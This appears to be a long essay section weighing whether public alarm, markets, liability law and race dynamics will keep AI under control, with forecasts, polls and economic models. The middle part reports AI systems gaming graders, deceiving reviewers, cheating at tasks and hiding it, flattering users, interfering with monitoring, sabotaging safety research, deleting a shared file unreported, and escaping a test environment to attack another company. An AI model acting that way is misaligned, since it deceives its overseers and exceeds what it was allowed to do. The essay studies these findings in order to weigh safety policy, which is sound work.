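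Barnett gave three reasons to expect this to continue. People think ahead, and they often listen to well-informed experts. AI will improve noticeably over years, so researchers will be able to demonstrate its failures and study them. And people naturally care about not being killed by AI. Barnett thought Yudkowsky's view had grown out of an older scenario, in which a small team builds an AI in a basement and it becomes vastly more capable within hours or weeks. Society would have no reason to regulate such a project beforehand, but by 2023 he considered this scenario very unlikely.

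Barnett then gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Testers might place a model in a simulation, question it after altering its internal settings, check its answers with a second model trained to detect lies, or look inside it for hidden motives.

Governments acted in 2023 while leading scientists still disagreed, which counts against the idea that they will do nothing until the danger is beyond dispute. But much of what they did took little effort and was easy to undo, and a new president revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Barnett's forecast is also compatible with catastrophe. Rules adopted in 2034 would fulfil it even if dangerous systems had arrived in 2030, and he said that such tests might not be foolproof. Of the six conditions for a successful intervention,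 his argument mostly supports the early ones, that people will notice, agree and want to act.

Barnett worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about a lack of rules. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even when the copying was legal. He therefore advised people already working on AI risk to spend less effort on getting regulation passed and more on making it good.

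### Forecasts that change the outcome

Sundar Pichai has suggested that the danger from AI is self-limiting. In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman put the probability that AI would destroy civilisation at about 10% and asked for Pichai's estimate. Pichai gave no number. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he said that organising all of humanity around a goal is very hard, but that people everywhere would eventually unite against the danger if it really was serious. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" and was optimistic because of it, although he thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

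Yudkowsky and Soares were appalled that the head of a company would race to build something he considered so dangerous and count on humanity to rally. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, they call his remark a particularly egregious example of a pattern in which technologists and politicians each rely on the other. They see the same pattern whenever politicians say that their country must win the AI race, because nobody can win it unless engineers first solve the technical problem. Like the students in the smoke experiment, institutions seem to take each other's calm as a sign that the problem is under control.

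Pichai's mechanism also works only if people know that the risk is high. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if nobody makes a serious effort to prevent it and 5% if people do, and that they make the effort only if they believe a forecast of at least 20%. If everyone believes a forecast below 20%, nobody makes the effort and the risk is 40%. If everyone believes a forecast of 20% or more, they make the effort and the risk falls to 5%. No forecast that everyone believes can therefore be accurate.

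That result depends on the sharp threshold. If effort instead rose steadily with the forecast, from none at a forecast of 0% to full effort at 40%, the risk in percentage points would be 40 − 0.875 × the forecast, and a forecast of about 21% would be accurate.

An optimist in the original example can be right to expect a 5% risk only while enough other people are worried. If she persuades them to share her view, her estimate becomes too low. Schubert himself wrote that optimistic predictions may also be self-defeating, and that it would be dangerous to let the idea of sleepwalk bias reduce people's efforts.

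The example means that a quiet outcome does not prove the pessimists' alarm was foolish. But people who were simply wrong can say the same thing, as the argument over Y2K shows. Pessimists can guard against this by stating in advance how much effort they expect and how far it would reduce the risk. They also have a reason not to exaggerate. If the public learns to divide alarming forecasts by three, it will treat a 40% forecast as about 13%, make no effort, and leave the risk at 40%.

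A forecaster could avoid the problem by giving both numbers, 40% without the effort and 5% with it, which would be accurate whatever people did. Schubert suspected that this would motivate fewer people, because everyone assumes that someone will make the effort.

### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post on X, accusing both AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views within days. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received any equity, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

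If alarm rises with danger, similar warnings should attract more attention as AI becomes more capable. Lichtenberg (2026) collected figures that allow a rough test of this.

| Resignation | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 100 million within days |

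AI improved greatly between Leike's post and Sharma's, yet Sharma's got far fewer views, at least in its first two days. Seven months later, Coxon's got about a hundred times as many views as Sharma's. The danger may well have grown in those months. Two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment during the summer, and in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. But the danger is very unlikely to have grown a hundredfold, and Coxon's message was not new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent figures had been giving similar odds for years.

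Lichtenberg offers two other explanations. Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, largely over issues like electricity bills, so by September many were ready to hear something bad about the industry. The post may also have set off what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the reaction is weak evidence for or against the claim.

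Yudkowsky's prediction about panics was fairly accurate on timing, since much of the timing seems to have had little to do with AI's abilities. It was less accurate on content, because he expected a Hollywood film to set off the panic and trivial dangers to dominate it, whereas an insider set off this one and it was about extinction. In *AI #185*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a "preference cascade", meaning that people admitted a fear they already had once they saw others admit it. This is very close to what Yudkowsky said a fire alarm does. However, Yudkowsky had allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end, so a late alarm does not refute him.

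Opinions changed much less than attention did. In a poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39% in a month, which was within the poll's margin of error (Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026)). Many had probably made up their minds already, since 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

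Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). Both groups face the same AI, so something besides the danger must be affecting how worried they are.

Politicians responded to Coxon within days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty. Over the next five weeks, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026), the United States and China began a dialogue on AI, and six AI companies signed an accord with the White House. This response was faster than most pessimists would have predicted,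 and it supports Barnett's view that politicians will not ignore the subject. But the talks and the accord will reduce the danger only if they change what companies build and how they test it.

In the week of the resignation, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the companies as "full speed ahead" even as they asked for regulation or a global pause. On 15 September, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the heads of leading AI companies had joined the calls for a slowdown. It also covered OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra and concerns that the model was harder to monitor for signs of misalignment.

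## Whether companies profit from AI that stays under control

Companies might keep AI under control even without public alarm, because they could earn more money that way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but remained tools that people controlled. They expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control of AI too, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

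### Why obedient AI should sell better

If an AI system ignores customers' instructions, they have to check and redo its work, so they will pay less for it or switch to a rival's. A developer therefore has a reason to make its AI obedient even if nobody there has thought about catastrophe. In many industries, safety is an expense that customers hardly notice, but some of the engineering that makes AI safer also makes it more useful. For example, customers will pay for a coding agent (an AI system that carries out programming tasks with little supervision) that doesn't delete the wrong files.

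Buyers also extend their trust gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no organisation would give an AI system great power before it had done well at less important tasks, and that a system which took its orders too literally would fail at those. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. This is their answer to a famous thought experiment in which an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do it.

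A buyer who sees an agent complete 300 tasks in such a trial without a fault can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1%, because an agent that fails at 1% of tasks has only about a 5% chance of completing all 300. But this assumes that the buyer would notice a failure, and that the agent will behave the same way when the tasks become more important.

Katja Grace argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that buyers would favour AI systems that pursue goals only within limits. The most dangerous kind of AI would pursue a single goal by every effective means, but it would be a nuisance to its owner, who can seldom list everything it should leave alone. Grace noted that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI that managed Walmart's business could make plans and forecasts without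 trying to manipulate everybody's brains.

Grace added that buyers would probably still choose systems with more autonomy than would be best for society, because some of the side effects would harm other people. She also described a possible future in which most demand was for systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Demand has since moved toward agents, which businesses rely on more and more. This shows that buyers will accept a good deal of autonomy when it saves them work, but it doesn't refute her main argument, since an agent can also stay within limits.

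Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same temptation. They write that if a person has to approve everything an AI does, the person tends to approve things without checking them, or the product loses out to a less safe one. They prefer methods that take less time, such as audits, automatic cut-offs, and giving a system access only to what it needs. They also expect the risk of errors to discourage companies from giving up too much control. That is plausible for errors that soon cost the company money.

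### Transport and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from self-driving cars, where they think differences in safety helped cause differences in commercial success. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety results. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo and was due to close in 2025. Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers as test subjects, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

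Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, was rich enough to be patient. Regulators also punished carelessness, as customers did. Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and say that the constant threat of losing a licence restrained the whole industry. The case therefore supports a combination of markets and regulation better than markets alone.

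Social media turned out differently. The algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. Narayanan and Kapoor say the companies arguably gave too little attention to safety, while TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations. They offer two explanations for the contrast with transport. First, investigators can usually tell whether a vehicle was at fault in a crash, and the news damages its maker immediately. If a teenager becomes depressed after years of scrolling, it is extremely hard to say how much the app contributed, and researchers still disagree about the effects in general. Second, transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the early decades of the car, people did not think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

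Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An AI that openly attacked a power grid would be more like a crash. An AI that gave slightly dishonest advice to millions of people, or did safety research slightly worse than it could, would be more like a social media feed, because nobody could easily trace the harm to its source. Companies have much less financial reason to prevent the second kind of harm.

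They also point out that companies in many industries, including garment making, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation, have competed by neglecting safety. Customers could not easily judge how safe a product or workplace was, and the companies did not bear the full cost of accidents. This kind of competition ended once regulation made them bear that cost.

### The update that flattered its users

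In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its model GPT-4o that users had liked in a trial, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to how the company trains its models. The model answers a prompt, several "reward signals" score the answer on such things as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked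 like an improvement, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

None of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

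The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

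Afterwards the company promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to give more weight to its expert testers' opinions, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if users seemed happy. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

The speed of the repair supports the commercial argument. In less than a week, and without an order from a regulator, OpenAI replaced a product used by hundreds of millions of people. But users' approval had also helped cause the fault and persuaded the company to overrule the people who had noticed something wrong. The flattery was crude enough for OpenAI to notice within two days. A subtler version might have stayed in place and made ChatGPT more popular.

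Later events suggest this demand was real. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about losing the older model that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Many of them missed GPT-4o's warmth, though they were not asking for the April update. By late 2026 several American states were suing OpenAI over harm ChatGPT had allegedly done to users.

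### Obedience that customers can check

A system might also learn to appear obedient when it isn't. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described this worry in detail in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022). She imagined a company that trains a model by rewarding whatever its human reviewers rate highly. Reviewers make mistakes, so a model that aims for the highest rating will sometimes score better than an honest one by telling them what they want to hear or hiding a failure. If the company penalizes the deception that reviewers catch, the model may only learn to avoid getting caught.

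Customers also judge whether an AI is obedient, usually with less time and information than its developer. If they reward AI that looks obedient, companies have a commercial reason to make it look obedient. An AI that only looks obedient may not lose anyone money until it has an opportunity to gain something by disobeying.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a similar warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to Forbes Australia, he worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

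Researchers call this kind of cheating "reward hacking", and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects evidence of it for MIRI. Some cases involve no intention to deceive. A model trained to recognise pneumonia in chest scans learned instead to recognise which scans came from hospitals with more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Other cases look more like Cotra's scenario. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, investigated what OpenAI's model o3 would do when a person's instructions conflicted with what the grading system rewarded. The model strongly favoured the grading system, and increasingly so as training progressed.

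Rogero also describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat during training and then became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a customer who tried the model in a chat would have thought that Anthropic had fixed it. Developers had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, so that it did not learn to disobey when it cheated. But this method has gaps, and nobody understands well why it works.

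Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect its lies, and protect the systems it might attack. Customers also have good reason to pay for this work, because an agent that cheats at programming produces bad software. If they are right, cheating should become rarer as companies compete for business customers.

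A new set of tests gives some idea of whether that is happening. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario where an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

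| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

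The low figures show that developers can train capable agents that rarely cheat, at least on tasks like these. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, although the estimates are imprecise (the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%). An earlier study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggests that developers can control the problem. It found no link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and CyberScoop reported that the researchers blamed the companies' training methods.

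Public comparisons may also strengthen market pressure. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) notes that most published safety data comes from the developers themselves and says the tracker should help businesses compare the risks of different models. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

If poorly controlled AI makes no business sense, as the commercial argument claims, it is hard to explain why Google and xAI released models that cheat in more than half of all runs. Buyers may not have known about the cheating, since there was no public ranking of this kind before December. Some buyers of Flash, Google's cheaper line of models, may also accept more cheating in exchange for a lower price. Sales over the next year would be better evidence than the cheating rates of whether customers punish cheating.

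Even an agent that cheats in only 0.8% of runs has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, if the runs are independent. Customers may not find out. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all the models in AISI's study cheated and most would not admit it when asked. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs.

Good behaviour on small tasks may also not carry over to other settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that used six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. A buyer who tested one agent alone would miss this, and could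 get very different behaviour after putting hundreds of them to work together.

In September 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* reported that the model carried out forbidden cyberattacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The attacks were simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which did best in Gray Swan's tests, is a later version and may behave better. But those tests measured cheating at office work, and a low rate of it is weak evidence about what a model will do during a cyberattack exercise.

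Customers have no influence over behaviour they never see. Much of the danger may come from companies using their own models internally, before releasing them or without ever releasing them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid such an embarrassment, but customers trying out its products could not have warned it.

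### Who pays when something goes wrong

A company that builds AI may spend too little on safety even if the AI's mistakes harm only the businesses that use it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then decides how much extra safety training to pay for, and finally the firms compete for customers.

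A firm's cost for each unit it sells is a + b/n^β. The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b scales the accident costs that training can reduce, n is the effective amount of safety training data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces those accident costs. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much data to halve them.

Tsoy found that the competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Competition can therefore increase spending on safety, which is consistent with the commercial argument.

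The provider has a weaker incentive, because its spending makes the model safer for every firm but it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose that extra training costs $60 million and is worth $100 million to the firms. If the provider can recover only half of that benefit in higher fees, it would lose $10 million on the training, even though the provider and the firms together would gain $40 million. Tsoy concludes that the provider may underinvest in safety. A legal minimum standard would raise safety spending, but a very strict one might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

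This model deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. In a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people who had never bought the product. Economists call this an externality, a harm to people other than those whose decision causes it.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has an AI with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and a $20 billion safety measure would halve that chance.

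| | Expected loss without the measure | Expected loss with it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| The company | At most $5 billion | At most $2.5 billion | At most $2.5 billion |

After its cost, the measure leaves society as a whole $30 billion better off but the company at least $17.5 billion worse off. The company would have to be worth $4 trillion to break even on it. A company could be rational, well informed and anxious to avoid disaster, and still decide against the measure.

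The difference arises because a company cannot lose more than it has. Under limited liability, its shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the damages a court might order.

This calculation leaves out the executives' own lives. Limited liability would not protect them from extinction, and most people would give up a lot of money to avoid a 1% chance of death. But executives may think their own chance of disaster is lower than that, or that a less careful rival will build the same system if they hold back. Fear for their own lives did not stop the company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement from continuing to develop AI.

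*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a way to correct the incentive. Nobody can sue after an extinction, and suing a bankrupt company achieves little. Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims, when a smaller accident reveals that a company was also risking something far worse. The extra amount would reflect the catastrophe that could have happened. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

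In the example above, the company ignores $95 billion of the expected damage because it could pay only $5 billion of the $100 billion. Suppose it also has a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. To make up the difference, a court would have to set punitive damages for the smaller accident at $190 billion, since half of that is $95 billion. If the safety measure also halved the chance of the smaller accident, it would save the company $47.5 billion in expected punitive damages. With the original $2.5 billion, the company's benefit would be $50 billion, the same as society's.

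The proposal depends on smaller accidents being fairly common. If the chance of one were 10%, the punitive damages would have to be $950 billion, which is more than the company could pay. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and for most accidents $190 billion would be far above that limit. And if an AI only appeared obedient, as Cotra described, a company could reduce its expected damages by preventing the smaller, visible accidents while leaving the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

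Insurance might make companies more careful before anything goes wrong, but it can also make them less careful, because an insured company loses less from an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm overall. Insurers can inspect companies' work, charge careful companies less, refuse to cover those that ignore good practice, and fund safety research. But they have also underpriced policies to win business and encouraged clients to comply only superficially or hide information.

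Trout argues that insurance adds less where accidents are small or harm the company's own customers, because market pressure already encourages care. It could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. He proposes that the law require major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A specialised insurer would cover them, ideally one the developers own jointly. Trout would not let a company meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. He works for a company that insures AI, but it did not fund the research.

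A lower premium alone would not persuade the company in the example. If it had to buy $100 billion of cover, the safety measure would reduce the insurer's expected payout from $1 billion to $500 million. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, the company would get back only $500 million of the $20 billion the measure costs. The insurer would have much more influence if the law barred the company from operating without cover. The insurer could then refuse to cover the company without the measure, and the company would risk its entire $500 billion business by rejecting it. Trout does not expect the market to produce an insurer like this by default, so legislators would have to act first.

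## Why competing companies may take risks that none of them wants

The company in that example only had to weigh a safety measure against its own losses. A company with rivals must also consider what they will do while it waits. Race dynamics are the pressure to move faster, or spend less on safety, because a rival might get ahead. This pressure is a serious problem for the argument that institutions will prevent a catastrophe, because it could affect even companies that see the danger and want to slow down.

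For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. Competition between developers or states was among the five most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less than an existential catastrophe. The survey measures experts' concern, but explaining why sensible companies would behave this way requires a model.

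### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability level, between 0 and 1 in the examples below, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

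A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

The model's predictions are equilibria, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose every team's ability is public and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only with a level below s − 0.3. Its payoff from winning would then be just under s − 0.3, so it gains by cutting its precautions that far if s − 0.3 is greater than (1 − e)s, its payoff from losing. To avoid tempting the runner-up, the leader must choose a safety level of at most 0.3/e. With an enmity (e) of 1, the leader can choose at most 0.3,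 so the risk of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, it can choose 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 1/(number of teams × enmity), capped at 1. The table compares the two situations.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's ability | Average risk if everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
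| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The risk rises with more teams, which make the race closer, and with more enmity, which makes losing worse. More surprisingly, it also rises when teams have information about each other, because a leader who knows that the race is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead. A wider range of ability lowers the risk. For example, if ability ranged from 0 to 2, two uninformed teams with an enmity of 1 would take full precautions.

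*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that information about rivals could lead states to compete less if it shows they are far apart, or to race harder if it shows they are close.

The risk in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model depends heavily on enmity, which measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing to a rival (an enmity of 0.1), two informed teams create an average risk of about 10%. People who care about their own survival should have low enmity. But a company's finances may give it high enmity, because losing the race could bankrupt it, and its shareholders could lose no more money in a catastrophe than in a bankruptcy.

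### When a shared disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a bleaker result, first circulated in December 2025. Two players are close to deploying AGI. Whoever goes first pays a cost, I. If the AI is safe, its value is V, and the second player gets a share S of that value. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss of D. When the probability of safety is π, the expected payoffs are:

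- Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Suppose the AI is worth 100, the cost is 10, the probability of safety is 50%, and the second player gets nothing.

| Loss from a disaster | Payoff from going first | Payoff from coming second | Advantage of going first |
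|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 40 |
| 10,000 | −4,960 | −5,000 | 40 |

Making the disaster ten times as large doesn't change the advantage of going first. Players still race as soon as the AI is worth more than 20, but with a possible loss of 1,000, going first is profitable only if the AI is worth more than 1,020. Tan calls the range between these figures, where players race at an expected loss, the "suicide region". A bigger disaster widens it by raising the upper figure and not the lower one.

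If a player thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, the possible loss no longer cancels out and instead makes racing more attractive. With a possible loss of 10,000, a player who believes its AI is five percentage points less likely to cause that loss expects to gain another 500 by going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified their projects in a similar way.

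The cancellation depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. The comparison between going first and coming second also leaves out the possibility that both players wait. Tan defends this by arguing that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to keep going.

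More generally, racing is worthwhile for a company if the expected gain is greater than the extra risk of a disaster multiplied by the loss from one. In the table, the expected gain is assumed to be 50 units.

| Risk added by racing | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| None, because a rival will create the same risk anyway | No loss is large enough |
| 0.1 percentage points | More than 50,000 |
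| 1 percentage point | More than 5,000 |
| 10 percentage points | More than 500 |

The first row shows Tan's result. Even if racing adds only one percentage point of risk, a large enough potential loss deters it, and extinction would be an enormous loss to anyone who counted it in full. The argument therefore depends on how much risk one company adds.

A company can still add to the total risk when it has a dangerous rival. If two companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 19%. It falls to 10% if one of them stops, so each company adds nine percentage points. The added risk would be close to zero if only the first company to build AGI ever deployed it, or if another company replaced any that stopped.

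Companies may also ignore most of the loss, as the $500 billion company described earlier does. A much smaller expected gain would then make racing worthwhile to them.

### Three models from 2026

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more companies share the same total resources, they devote more of those resources to speed, and the risk of doom rises.

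They also found that above a critical number of companies, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. With fewer companies, each expects to benefit from achieving it. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why companies race at an expected loss: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a company even if it stayed out of the race, so it might as well try to win. This resembles Tan's result, except that here the number of competitors determines whether companies race at a loss.

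The model's main results are qualitative. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but they can also make it safer if there are few companies. A company that credibly commits to moving slowly should cause its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Companies may also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds all of them reduces the pressure to keep up.

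*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race. Three companies start with AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and finish with AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The danger rises with the AI's abilities and falls as safety research accumulates. Gan's starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan compares the race with development under a common rule that sets the same research effort for every company.

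| Situation | Time to the finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule that is best for the companies jointly | 69 months | 6% |

In the last row, the companies maximise their own joint payoff and ignore everyone else's losses. Even so, they would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 0.06%, which is close to a halt.

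Gan measures total danger with a number, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. A 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Acting together, the companies would accept another month of delay if it reduced H by at least 0.0025, which is enough to make up for getting their profits a month later. A racing company would require a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 is for the later profits, 0.005 is there because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.075 is for the chance of winning a commercial prize by getting there first.

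One company can't achieve much alone in this model. If it adopts the rule in the last row, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and that drop is about 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. Companies respond to a requirement for more safety research by racing harder, which offsets part of the benefit. Raising safety research from 5% of computing power to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow this race.

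Gan describes the figures as an illustration, not an estimate. Gan chose the value of a head start to make companies use 50% of their computing power for research, so the model does not predict how hard they race. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the gap is much smaller. Delay also helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. Otherwise, it would just prolong the danger, and even companies acting together would not slow down.

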